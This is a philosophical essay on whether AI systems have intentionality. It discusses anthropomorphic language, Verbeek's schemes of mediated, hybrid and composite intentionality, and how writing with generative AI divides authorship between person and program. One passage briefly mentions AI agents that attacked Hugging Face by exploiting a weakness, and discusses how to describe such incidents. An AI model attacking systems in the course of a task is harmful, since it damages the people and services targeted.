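Watson was writing mainly about the image classifiers of his time, and some of his criticisms are now out of date. Language models, for example, can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. More fundamentally, these faults show only that networks differ from people, not that they lack intentionality. Saying that a network mistook a panda for a gibbon treats its output as being about the animal, if only in the derived sense.

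His ethical argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the faults. Watson says that people who make risky decisions should be accurate, trustworthy and responsible. Even a program as accurate as a human expert can't take responsibility for a patient's death, and the person who chose to let it decide is still responsible. We're tempted to assume that an accurate program has the other two qualities because all three often go together in human experts. Watson accepts that human comparisons can help explain a complex model to beginners, but he objects to using them to guide ethical judgment.

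Trust seems to depend more on apparent competence than on an apparent mind. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who had watched the tool video trusted the outputs of language models more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 on the seven-point scale). If anything, this suggests that calling a chatbot a tool can also make people trust it too much.

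Chen and colleagues' second experiment also tested behaviour. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference overall. But when Theta's replies contradicted themselves, participants agreed with it 62% of the time on average, and those who had watched the machine video agreed 57% of the time. Explaining how a language model works may therefore make people more alert to its mistakes. This finding supports giving such explanations, but it does not yet justify banning words such as "believes".

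People can also defer to a machine for reasons that have little to do with whether it seems human. For example, we often trust a pocket calculator without checking it, and not because it reminds us of a person. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, people who could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems did worse than people working alone when the assistant's answers were wrong, and consulting it made them more confident. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features caused these effects.

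The worry that such talk excuses makers has more direct support. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor's finding that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for a harm between the system and its creators. This matters for how companies and journalists should describe accidents. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" may be accurate, but it leaves out the company that was running them.

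Avoiding the language of goals has risks too. An engineer who refuses to ask what the agents were trying to achieve may fix the one weakness they exploited and leave them just as likely to look for another. It is safer to say both what the agents were pursuing and who set them to work.

### Is it anthropocentric to refuse?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that fear of anthropomorphism can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to judge language models by human standards without good reason. They describe two ways researchers may do this.

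One mistake is to assume that a model which fails a test lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, we could ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied," or we could check which one it gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the direct check often gives better results, because answering a question *about* grammar is an additional task. Comparisons with people can be unfair for similar reasons. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

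The other mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A network that has memorised a long list of sums can't really add, because it will fail on a sum that isn't on the list. But Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that has learned a general method can add, even if no person adds that way. They reply to the objection that human thought is the only clear example we have by saying that it should be where we start looking, not a list of conditions that everything else must meet.

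Some critics of anthropomorphism would agree with much of this. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces the habit of comparing machines to people back to Turing's test and to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, with its description of problems as "now reserved for humans". A researcher who relies on that comparison may overestimate a model when it sounds like a person and underestimate it when it fails in a way no person would.

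The argument is harder to apply to intentionality than to arithmetic. Everyone agrees on what counts as a correct sum, so we can recognise an unfamiliar method of addition by its results. People don't agree on what counts as having an intention, and someone who thinks it requires experience may have a reason other than prejudice. Millière and Rathkopf's own example of the memorised sums also shows that good results aren't enough for them and that, like Block, they care how a system gets its results.

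One way to tell a principled requirement from a prejudice is to apply it to living things as well. Requiring speakers to be answerable for what they say is too strict, because it would deny aboutness to dogs and babies. Requiring experience passes this test more easily, since we attribute intentions to people and many animals, and most of us think they have experiences. But it passes partly because we have never had to deal with a creature that made plans and felt nothing.

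## Mediated, hybrid and composite intentionality

Even a machine that intends and experiences nothing can change how a person is directed at the world. *Cyborg intentionality* (Verbeek, 2008) distinguishes three forms of the resulting intentionality. Verbeek uses "cyborg" more broadly than its usual sense of a being that is half organic and half technological. For him, someone who reads a thermometer already has "cyborg intentionality", because she couldn't have that experience without the device.

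Verbeek arrived at the three forms by examining the dashes in Ihde's formulas. Each dash stands for a relation that Ihde doesn't specify further, and Verbeek thinks the dashes hide important differences.

### Three schemes

| Form | Ihde's scheme | Verbeek's scheme | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated | (human – technology) → world | (human – technology) → world | Nothing |
| Hybrid | (human – technology) → world | (human / technology) → world | A slash replaces the dash between human and technology |
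| Composite | human → (technology – world) | human → (technology → world) | An arrow replaces the dash between technology and world |

In *mediated* intentionality, a person's intentionality works through a technology, as when someone sees a tree through glasses. The scheme in the table shows the clearest case. Verbeek also counts reading a thermometer and sitting in an air-conditioned room as mediated, but not alterity relations such as using a cash machine.

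The slash in the *hybrid* scheme means that the human and the technology have physically merged. Verbeek's examples are microchips that improve the sight of visually impaired people, antidepressants, artificial heart valves and pacemakers. He argues that when someone hears through a hearing aid, we can distinguish her share in the experience from the device's. He thinks this is impossible with an implant, because a new entity that isn't entirely human experiences the world.

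The second arrow in the *composite* scheme stands for the technology's own directedness. A thermometer is directed at temperature, a spectrograph at the frequencies of light, and an ultrasound scanner at how things reflect sound. The person is directed at the result. Verbeek thinks this happens whenever a device produces a representation for someone to read, so the thermometer belongs under both "mediated" and "composite". Only "composite" implies that the thermometer has a directedness of its own, since we can say that it mediates someone's knowledge of the cold without crediting it with any.

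### Starlight and impossible objects

Verbeek's main examples of composite intentionality are works of art. Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight, keeping the shutter open for several hours. A deer that stood in front of a tree for one minute of a three-hour exposure would leave hardly a trace, because the camera collects light from the same spot for the other 179 minutes. Ripples on a lake and the movements of leaves disappear in the same way, and only lasting things remain. Verbeek compares this to Husserl's method of varying a thing in imagination to find what is essential to it.

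Verbeek calls this *augmented* intentionality, an artificially expanded form of human vision, and says the pictures show the world as it would look if we didn't need to blink. That can't be right, because the eye doesn't accumulate light for hours as the camera does. Someone who never blinked would still see the deer walk past. This difference is a better reason than his for distinguishing the camera's selectivity from ours.

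His other example is the work of De Realisten ("The Realists"), who make stereographs. A stereograph shows each eye a different photograph, and the viewer's visual system combines them into one scene with depth. De Realisten photographed objects of the same shape in materials that can't blend, such as wood and bronze. Presumably one eye sees the wooden version and the other the bronze one, since viewers see a realistic solid object that couldn't exist. Verbeek calls this *constructive* intentionality, because the work produces a new reality instead of representing an existing one.

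The camera recorded real wood and real bronze, but neither photograph contains the impossible object that combines them. That object appears only when somebody looks at both photographs. The viewer's experience is directed at something that doesn't exist, as a reader's love of Anna Karenina is. The stereographs are therefore good evidence that people and devices can produce an experience together, but they only weakly support the claim that the camera was directed at what the viewer sees.

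Verbeek also writes that De Realisten "gave" their camera an "intentionality", and puts the noun in quotation marks. Hooijmans, too, decided how long to leave his shutter open. If the artists gave the cameras their directedness, that directedness looks derived, although how light builds up on a picture over three hours doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

### A cochlear implant and a pacemaker

Michael Chorost could hear fairly well with hearing aids until he suddenly became completely deaf at 36. *Cyborg Life* (Mazis, 2008) discusses Chorost's account of the next four years with a cochlear implant. In an ordinary ear, about 15,000 tiny hairs pass sound on to the nerves. Chorost had 16 electrodes instead. A microphone held on by a magnet picked up the sound. A processor at his waist turned it into data, and chips in his skull used the data to fire the electrodes.

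FutureLearn's *Verbeek’s theory of technological mediation* lists cochlear implants and pacemakers as cases of "fusion", which gives rise to hybrid intentionality. Chorost's experience with his implant doesn't fit this easily. At first he felt like "the receptor of a flood of data", and voices on his car radio sounded like "pseudo-English". Once, while driving and thinking about a Halloween costume, he noticed that he had understood parts of the broadcast, but when he tried to listen, it turned back into nonsense. Over weeks and months his brain adapted to the new signals, and he found that he could understand his mother on the telephone. He thought that believing he could understand her had helped.

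The electrodes were in Chorost's skull throughout, but his relation to the sounds changed long after the surgery, so the merging of body and implant can't explain the change. In the early months he seems closer to someone struggling with a foreign language than to a being that hears in a new way. But "hermeneutic" doesn't quite fit either, because he couldn't step back from the sounds and interpret them, as a person can look at a thermometer and then work out what it means. Concentrating harder made the sounds less intelligible. *Embodying a translation technology* concludes that the relation between an implant's wearer and her world "defies easy categorization" and is a distinct form of embodiment.

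The operation also did not make the human and technological shares indistinguishable. In the early months Chorost was all too aware of the machine's share. Later he may have been unable to say which features of a voice came from the processor and which from his own brain, but someone who has worn glasses since childhood can't say what they contribute to her view of a tree either. This inseparability comes with practice, and it can also develop with devices outside the body.

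A pacemaker poses the opposite problem. It is as thoroughly merged with the body as a cochlear implant, and its wearer needs no practice, but it doesn't present anything to her. She sees a tree the same way as before. She may need the pacemaker to stay alive, and therefore to see the tree at all, but she needs her liver for the same reason. Many pacemakers monitor the heartbeat, so the device arguably has its own directedness towards the heart. Even then, its wearer isn't directed at her heart or at anything else through the device.

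Antidepressants are a better example for Verbeek. They can change how the world appears to someone, perhaps by making tomorrow's plans seem worth the effort again. But good news can do this too, and the drug doesn't select or present any aspect of those plans. It changes the person's intentionality without adding any of its own.

Mazis concludes that becoming a cyborg "does not require literal physical fusion". For him, a person becomes a cyborg when a machine changes how they relate to the world in a way that is no longer optional. A chip that leaves this relation unchanged doesn't make anyone a cyborg. Chorost at first held that cyborgs are "physically fused with equipment", because he didn't want the word to cover everybody. He later became less insistent, but his worry was reasonable. One of Mazis's examples is a person whose sense of her family's past changes when a machine finds that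 she has inherited a genetic defect. A letter from a relative with the same news could change it in the same way, so this change alone shouldn't make her part machine.

Mazis is still right that fusion isn't the important thing for intentionality. Phenomenologists have long been interested in bodily experience beyond what *Postphenomenological Re-embodiment* (Ihde, 2012) calls the "skinbag" body, so it would be strange for them to treat the skin as a border now. Whether a device is inside the body matters a great deal for surgery and for who can switch it off. But to find out how it affects the wearer's intentionality, we have to compare how things appear to her with and without it.

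### What "adding" means

Verbeek defines composite intentionality as the result of "adding" a technology's intentionality to a person's, but his own scheme, human → (technology → world), shows one directedness nested inside another. Unlike in addition, the order of the terms matters. Exchanging the first two gives technology → (human → world), which would describe a camera that records where a radiologist looks while she examines a scan.

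It also says that the person is directed at the *way* the technology is directed. This fits a gallery visitor who marvels at what a three-hour exposure leaves out, but it fits the radiologist less well. When the scan classifier draws a box, she usually wants to know about the patient's lung. She thinks about the program's selectivity only when she suspects a problem, for example that it has responded to the scanner's grain.

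Redaelli nevertheless thinks that AI shows composite intentionality "to the highest degree". His 2022 paper takes Verbeek's remark about revealing a reality that only technologies can experience and applies it to intelligent systems. Verbeek made that remark about the artists in *Cyborg intentionality*. The hospital, by contrast, bought its classifier to find tumours, which pathologists can examine without it.

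Redaelli also changes the account of how the two intentionalities combine. He says composite intentionality is "a result, not merely a summation", because AI systems make decisions autonomously and adapt to their conditions. He isn't consistent about this, since he says in a footnote that people's prejudices get into an algorithm through the "addition" of human intentionality to the machine's. But the two readings lead to different predictions about the radiologist and her program.

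Suppose 100 scans contain a tumour. Working alone, the radiologist would find 80 of them and the program would mark 85, with 70 in common. If their contributions simply add up, the two together should find every tumour that either would have found alone. In practice each might affect what the other achieves:

| Who would find the tumour working alone | Scans | Found if the contributions add up | Found when she works with the program |
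|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Only the program | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 87 |

In this invented case, the absence of a box reassures the radiologist, and she misses six tumours she would otherwise have noticed. She also dismisses four correct boxes as false alarms. Twice, a box in the wrong place makes her examine that part of the lung more carefully, and she finds a tumour beside the box. Together, the radiologist and the system do better than either alone, but worse than the sum of their separate performances.

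So Redaelli's "result" is the better description whenever such effects occur, and a hospital could measure them. But the effects don't support the reason he gives. The classifier's parameters are fixed, so it draws the same boxes whatever the radiologist does, and only she adapts. Pencil marks left by a careless colleague could affect her in the same ways, and nobody would say the marks had any intentionality beyond what he gave them. Interaction shows that we can't predict what the pair will find by adding up what each would find alone, but it doesn't show that both have intentionality.

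The result reading also makes composite intentionality harder to distinguish from hybrid intentionality. Redaelli quotes Verbeek's claim that people and technologies "do not have a separate existence anymore" to answer critics who took technological intentionality to be independent of human beings. But if the human and technological shares in a composite are inseparable, only physical merging distinguishes it from a hybrid, and physical merging has turned out to matter little.

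Composite intentionality can have two identifiable contributors even if we can't say how much of the joint result is due to each. In a rectangle 3 metres wide and 4 metres long, we can't say how much of the 12 square metres is due to the width, but we can still tell the width from the length. Similarly, the hospital may be unable to divide the credit for 87 tumours between the radiologist and the program, but it can turn the program off and see what she finds without it. The technology's contribution may be only to select and present.

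### Was there ever a purely human intentionality?

Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, thinks that the idea of hybrid intentionality rests on a mistake about people. His main objection is roughly this:

1. Postphenomenologists hold that technologies help to constitute how people are directed at the world.
2. Verbeek presents implants and modern drugs as producing, for the first time, an intentionality that isn't entirely human.
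3. They could do so for the first time only if human intentionality had previously been free of technology.
4. By the first premise, it never was.

He supports the second premise with Verbeek's conclusion that technology "has started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings" and that intentionality used to be exclusively human.

Pavanini also objects that Verbeek elsewhere insists postphenomenologists must keep people and technologies distinct, which is impossible if the two fuse. Ihde avoided the problem by leaving out technologies, such as medical drugs, that people can't distinguish from themselves in experience. Pavanini also questions what is new about the hybrids. He sees no reason why an antidepressant should merge with a person when a traditional medicinal infusion doesn't, or an implant when a denture or a tattoo doesn't.

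His alternative comes from Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, who hold that technology helped to make human beings what they are. In Stiegler's account, artefacts preserve the experience of the people who made them, so each generation inherits tools and pictures as well as genes. It also inherits surroundings that earlier generations have altered, in which people who handle tools well are more likely to survive. Stiegler calls this "artificial selection". Pavanini gives the example of chipping flints. The first people to do it injured their fingers and made many useless tools, but once a group depended on the practice, those who were good at it had an advantage, and their descendants came to depend on it even more.

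Sloterdijk describes human self-domestication. Clothes, shelters and fires protected our ancestors from cold and predators, and the people who did best in these artificial conditions weren't always those best adapted to the wild. Pavanini adds that the oldest known stone tools, from Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, while the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.8 million years ago. If these dates are right, technology is older than humanity and humans have always been cyborgs.

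Verbeek has a good reply to the main objection. He says that the *concept* of intentionality used to be exclusively human, which could be a remark about philosophers' habits rather than about our ancestors. In the same paper he cites Stiegler's view that people have always been cyborgs "in a sense", and he says that even the intentionality of someone using a mobile phone isn't entirely human. He also distinguishes the idea that people and technologies make each other what they are, which he attributes to Stiegler, from the idea that they physically fuse. Pavanini tends to treat these as one idea, but someone can believe that people and technologies have always shaped each other in this way and that their physical fusion is fairly new.

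FutureLearn's account of Verbeek's theory also says that "we cannot be human without technologies", and *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* says that, for postphenomenologists, "there is no purely subjective consciousness". If so, a hybrid would differ from people whom technology had shaped in other ways, and we would not need to suppose that anyone was ever free of technology.

The question about the denture is harder to answer. Verbeek says that a hybrid relation "physically alters the human", but so do a medicinal infusion, learning to read, and the many months of practice that altered Chorost's brain. Verbeek could sensibly treat hybrids as one end of a scale, with glasses somewhere in the middle, but he would then have to give up the claim that a new kind of entity begins to experience the world when a surgeon puts in a chip.

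Pavanini's alternative also has a difficulty, because "constitute" can refer to a thing's history or to what it consists of now. Pavanini cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's view that humans couldn't live on raw food alone. If cooking changed our digestion in this way, fire is part of the history of the human stomach but not part of the stomach itself. Similarly, tools may have shaped the brain of a woman who looks up at the moon, although she uses none of them to see it. Verbeek's schemes describe what contributes to an experience while someone is having it, which we can't learn from evolutionary history. Pavanini thinks the two approaches are different but not necessarily incompatible.

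His argument does more damage to the composite form if we apply it to a single life instead of a species. Adding the program's directedness to the radiologist's suggests that hers came first. It did in the sense that she could read scans before the hospital bought the classifier, but she learned to see a faint shadow *as* a tumour by studying thousands of images that other machines had made. The "human" at the left of Verbeek's scheme is therefore already someone whose way of seeing lungs depends on technology.

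## Writing and thinking with generative AI

A thermometer shows the same temperature to everyone who looks at it. In Verbeek's composite scheme, the thermometer is directed at the world and the person is directed at the result. The scheme fits less well when a device responds to the person using it.

Suppose Nina is writing to her local paper about the council's plan to close the library on Saturdays. She types "The council's plan is", and her word processor suggests "shortsighted" in grey, which she can accept by pressing a key. The program computed this word from what she had typed, and perhaps from letters she wrote last year, without measuring anything about the library. If the program is directed at anything, it is directed at Nina's text, yet its suggestion affects what she says next about the library.

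Nina accepts the suggested word and, further down, a whole sentence. A month later, when the council proposes to close the swimming pool too, she asks a chatbot for a complete letter and sends it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this writing is Nina's and what the program adds.

### Reversing the arrow

In *Material hermeneutic of digital technologies in the age of AI*, Wellner (2020) argued that digital technologies direct their users to certain meanings. To show this, she proposed reversing the arrow of intentionality in Ihde's formulas so that it points to the user.

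In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner (2024) applies this to all four of Ihde's relations. She also replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset" because an AI system gets its picture of the world from data.

| Ihde's relation | Wellner's version | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | A gate that opens only for faces it recognises |
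| Hermeneutic | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A newsfeed on a social network |
| Alterity | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | Autocomplete |
| Background | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | A program that analyses someone's browsing history |

She calls the new hermeneutic relation "maximum opacity", because users can't see how the algorithm selects what it shows them or what data it learned from. One of her cases is a translation program whose French and English data mentioned female politicians a fifth as often as male ones, although two in five members of the French parliament were women.

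Nina's word processor belongs in the alterity row. Wellner reports that WhatsApp's autocomplete often suggested changing the feminine form of a Hebrew word to the masculine, even though both were correct. Gmail's autocomplete responded to "I'm meeting an investor next week" with "Do you want to meet him?" Google explained that most investors are men, and later stopped the program from making suggestions that involved gender.

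These are good examples of influence, but Wellner's arrow no longer has one meaning. Ihde's formulas use it to show that someone is directed at something, while Wellner often uses it to show that an algorithm has power over someone. For example, she describes investment banks that estimate their brokers' moods from typing speed and use the results to restrain them when markets move sharply. She says the arrow points to the brokers because they are "subordinated" to the analysis. But a locked door also has power over whoever wants to get in, without being directed at anybody. The better reason for an arrow here is that the program picks out something about the brokers, which it would do even if the banks ignored the results.

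Reversing the arrow also removes too much. Someone who reads about a flood in a newsfeed is thinking about the flood, but nothing in I ← (algorithm – dataset) points from the reader to the world. Because the formula replaces "world" with "dataset", we can't use it to express the mismatch between the translation data and the French parliament that made the data misleading.

Wellner denies that the reversal makes users passive, but she also writes that they cannot resist. The woman who keeps rejecting the masculine form on WhatsApp is a counterexample to the second claim.

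It would be better to add a direction of intentionality than to reverse one. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo come close to this. They complain that in Verbeek's account a technology's intentionality points only towards the world, and they say that with generative AI it would also point back towards the person.

### Machines that interpret

Soraj Hongladarom introduced the term "machine hermeneutics" for the interpreting he thinks facial recognition programs do. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) summarizes his idea as a "double mediation", in which a person perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. For instance, a border guard who sees a name next to a traveller's face is looking at someone the program has already identified.

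Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, extend this to language models. They argue that a thermometer doesn't interpret anything, because its mercury expands and a person works out what that means, whereas ChatGPT relates a prompt to what it learned in training and adapts its answer to the user, at least by replying in the right language. They conclude that the model and the user together determine what the answer means. They think it is anthropocentric to demand a human kind of experience, since many animals make sense of their surroundings in ways foreign to us, but they don't claim that the model understands text as people do.

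Their main argument is that ChatGPT would be useless to us if it didn't understand language at all. But Searle designed his Chinese room to show that someone can give useful answers without understanding them. Even if his argument fails, usefulness alone can't settle whether ChatGPT understands language. They also say that if we deny that ChatGPT interprets, we put it on a level with a printed book. But a library catalogue that lists likely matches for a misspelt title falls between the two. It does more than a book, and few people would say that it interprets the title.

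A narrower version of their claim is more convincing. A language model uses context, so it can distinguish "shortsighted" in Nina's letter from the same word in an article about opticians, and this affects what the program suggests next. A thermometer has no directedness of this kind, but we can't tell from this comparison whether any state of the model represents the plan *as* shortsighted.

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren draw the relation as I → ChatGPT → (data-)world, with every arrow pointing away from the user. This is surprising, because they also speculate that ChatGPT uses a prompt to infer things about the user, such as gender, location and education.

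### From the extended mind to "midtended" cognition

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. They hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind if it does for him what memory does for Inga. It also has to be reliable, trustworthy and easy to consult. Gallagher (2013) quotes their general principle that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if we would readily call the same process cognitive inside the head. He remarks that this test may be rather conservative, because it still measures thinking by what could go on in a head.

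Otto's notebook stays as it is until somebody writes in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think this makes it a poor model for generative AI, which produces new material and anticipates what the person will do. They imagine a potter whose clay begins to shape itself in anticipation of her hands.

The difference undermines a common test, by which a tool has become part of someone's thinking if she uses it without noticing it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements, though she may feel that it simply does what she wants. Similarly, Nina may write most fluently when the program is contributing most.

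"Midtended" work falls between "intended" and "extended". A writer's work is midtended if a program's contributions become part of the way she intentionally produces it, and she keeps some sense of being its author. She has to adopt what the program offers, and producing text alongside it isn't enough.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare cases along two dimensions. *Width* is how much context the program responds to, and *depth* is how finely its contributions mix with the person's.

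| Level | Width: the program responds to | Depth: the program contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The last word | A finished product, such as a complete text |
| 1 | The previous sentence | A sentence or paragraph |
| 2 | The whole text so far | A word |
| 3 | Related documents, such as notes and sources | Something below the writer's notice, such as a single character |
| 4 | Everything the writer has ever written and read | Bodily movement, as with a prosthesis |
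| 5 | | Activity in the brain, through an implant |

The program might have suggested "bad" to Nina at a width of 1, but at a width of 4 it might suggest "shortsighted" because she has used that word about the council twice before.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call an exchange of finished products or whole creative units "conversation", and they count asking an image generator for a picture and waiting for the result as an example. Midtended cognition is finer-grained than that. At the deepest level, where a device would act on the brain itself, they speak of "introtension". Nina's three cases come out like this:

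| What the program supplies | What Nina intended beforehand | What she endorsed afterwards | Where the account places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shortsighted" | To criticise the plan, in a word she hadn't yet found | The charge that the council hasn't thought ahead | Midtended |
| "Families who stop coming on Saturdays may never come back." | To give some reason against the plan | A prediction that hadn't occurred to her | Unclear |
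| A complete letter about the pool | To send a letter opposing the closure | Every claim in it if she read it carefully, but little beyond its conclusion if she skimmed it | Conversation |

The sentence is hard to classify. A sentence is a creative unit, which makes the exchange a conversation, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also describe a sentence written with autocomplete as midtended. We can reconcile the two descriptions if the program supplies the sentence one word at a time and Nina accepts each word. But then the same ten words are midtended if she presses the key ten times and part of a conversation if she presses it once. Ten suggestions give her more chances to stop, but she may accept all ten without thinking, or consider a complete sentence for several minutes. Depth therefore measures how finely the contributions are mixed, and is much less useful for judging how far Nina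 is in control.

*Doom Researching* (2026) describes the use of AI in terms of what people hand over to it. A researcher who uses AI to find a reference or convert a unit still makes her own judgments, but one who lets it decide which questions matter and what to conclude does not. By this standard, a person can hand over more judgment by letting AI supply one word than by having it write a whole letter. If Nina was undecided about the library until "shortsighted" appeared, the program made the judgment for her, whereas she had already made up her mind about the pool when she asked for the letter. The paper also reports that Clark, who has applied the extended mind to generative AI, recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", or taking care over what we let AI do for us.

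The complete letter raises a different worry. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) argues that delegating a piece of writing moves composition outside the writer and breaks the continuity of her thinking. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock proposes that advanced tools may *extract* mental processes and skills from people instead of extending their minds. Both descriptions could fit Nina. The chatbot makes it easier for her to put pressure on the council, but she doesn't practise building an argument, and she may know less about the case for the pool than her letter suggests.

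### What the program's suggestions derive from

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call people's behaviour "purposeful", but they don't credit the program with purposes. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured" because people with purposes wrote the text that shaped its parameters, and "purpose-bounded" because further training, often on people's feedback, keeps its output within what people expect and value. They say the program has only what Searle calls derived intentionality, which is why they put "intentionality" in quotation marks when they describe an arrow from the technology to the person.

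Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see something new in the way one thing with derived intentionality can now produce another. A stop sign's intentionality is derived because its purpose comes from the people who put it there. Suppose that an AI system now uses traffic data to work out where a city's signs should go. In their terms, the system's intentionality is second-order derived and that of its layout is third-order derived. Tortoreto similarly describes the derived intentionality of language models as productive.

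"Derived" describes the meaning of Nina's word better than it describes why the program suggested it. "Shortsighted" gets its meaning from how English speakers use it. But none of the people whose writing trained the program had her library in mind, and its makers wanted it to suggest plausible words, not this one in particular. Something caused the word to appear at that point in her letter, but the word may express nobody's purpose until Nina uses it to criticise the council.

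In other cases a suggestion does carry someone's purpose. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call a market in such suggestions an "intention economy". They imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine until his AI glasses whisper the name of one, Txakoli Generative, whose promotion has been paid for. He might have chosen it anyway if he had noticed it on the list, but the same is true of two other wines. The example also shows why greater width doesn't guarantee that the result is authentically the user's. The glasses hold detailed information about his tastes, which makes it easier for someone else to influence his choice without his noticing.

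### Extended human agency

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) argues that AI systems are neither almost persons nor mere tools. The four Es describe thinking as *embodied*, *embedded* in its surroundings, *enacted* by engaging with them and *extended* by tools. Noller proposes an "extension relation" alongside Ihde's four relations, in which a language model helps to constitute how people think and act, beyond being something they use or interpret.

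But Noller denies that machines have intentions. He thinks they take part in the social setting in which people form intentions, so AI extends human agency. On his view, "shortsighted" is Nina's criticism, and the program has become part of how she makes it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo could agree, but they would insist that the letter has two sources of new text, only one of which has purposes. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren think the machine contributes more, because it adds an interpretation of its own. Wellner attributes to it an "intense" intentionality, directed at Nina.

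Yaghoobian (2025), in *The Writer In-between*, goes further and says that the whole formed by the writer and the tool does the writing, rather than either one alone. He recalls that Nietzsche turned to a typewriter when his sight was failing and observed that our writing tools also affect our thoughts. But if a typewriter can influence a writer's thoughts, such influence is no evidence that a tool shares in intentionality. Yaghoobian's description also leaves out a difference between Nina and her word processor. She can withdraw the letter, defend it at a public meeting or come to regret it, and the whole she forms with the program can do these things only because she can.

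Noller's view preserves this difference, but "extension" makes it sound as if the additions always serve the person who receives them. Noller himself doesn't believe this, and he cites the complaint that many digital systems serve the interests of companies, whereas older aids to thought, such as writing, generally served the people who used them. The diner's glasses extend the wine seller's agency at least as much as the diner's. Noller can still say that all of this agency is human, but we then have to ask whose agency each suggestion extends.

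### Is endorsement enough?

Someone could accept these descriptions and still deny that Nina's case requires a new concept. She read "shortsighted", judged that it fitted the plan and kept it. People do the same with words from a thesaurus. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves begin with someone who wants to criticize Gilles Deleuze's writing but can't find the right word until a colleague offers "abstruse". They say the speaker did hold this opinion and made the word his own. It would be odd to add that the opinion now belongs partly to the colleague.

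They would reply that people can midtend with one another too, as jazz musicians do when they improvise together. They also criticise the traditional theory of action, in which an agent's beliefs and desires specify the action before it begins. Writers do often discover what they want to say by writing it, but the objection doesn't depend on the traditional theory. Nina can form an intention when she sees a word on the screen, just as she can when a word comes into her head.

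Anscombe's question "Why?" helps to show how much Nina has endorsed. If we ask her why she called the plan shortsighted, she may say that winning readers back will cost more than the council saves. The word is then as much hers as any other in the letter. If she can say only that it came up, she intended to put some word there but hardly intended the criticism it makes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognise that people sometimes adopt suggestions out of trust, laziness or a fear that their own wording is worse. But their definition requires only a *sense* of authorship, which lazy writers may have even when scrupulous ones don't.

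Such feelings can be misleading, as the misplaced confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants suggests, although they were solving reasoning problems, not writing letters. Researchers therefore need to measure a writer's sense of ownership separately from a program's effect on her opinions. If two groups of writers used assistants that favoured opposite sides, and the groups' own opinions differed afterwards, this would show that the suggestions had influenced what the writers were willing to endorse. It wouldn't show that the assistants held opinions, because two biased sets of newspaper cuttings could have the same effect.

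Longo and Kudina discuss users who ask ChatGPT to describe them. They argue that these users interpret, contest and edit the descriptions, and try them out on other people. This supports the objection, because it means that endorsement is something users actively do and involves more than pressing a key.

The objection is right that the letter expresses Nina's intention, but her intention doesn't fully explain what the letter says. She compared "shortsighted" with the few words she could think of, not with all the words the program had ranked lower. If it had offered "cruel", she might have accepted that and gone on to write about lonely pensioners instead of the council's budget. We have to mention the program to explain why the letter makes one argument and not the other. "Midtended" is a useful word for this kind of writing, in which a program's contributions affect a text while its author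 is still working out what to say. But the word describes how Nina came to have her intention, which can still be hers alone.

Suppose a woman has a chatbot write most of a letter against the closure of a pool, and she only skims it before sending it. The letter states that 40,000 people swam there last year, but she never noticed the figure. She intended to send a letter against the closure, but she didn't intend to tell anyone how many people swim there. The figure's presence doesn't show that the chatbot intended to tell them either. So when a program writes most of the words, the text may contain a statement that nobody intended.

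## Groups of people and machines, and who answers for them

The woman who skimmed her chatbot's letter about the pool made a statement that nobody intended. Committees can do this without computers, since six people who each amend a report may produce a conclusion that none of them would have written. If some members of the group are programs, it becomes even harder to say whose view the result expresses. Philosophers make three claims about such groups, which are easy to confuse:

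- *Shared task*: people and devices each do part of the work of remembering, calculating or deciding.
- *Joint action*: people and machines do something together, as two people do when they carry a sofa upstairs.
- *Group attitudes*: the group as a whole has beliefs, goals or intentions of its own.

A shopper and a self-service till share the task of adding up a bill. But it's a stretch to say that they act together, and it would be very odd to say that they believe, as a group, that the bill comes to £12.

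### How a cockpit remembers

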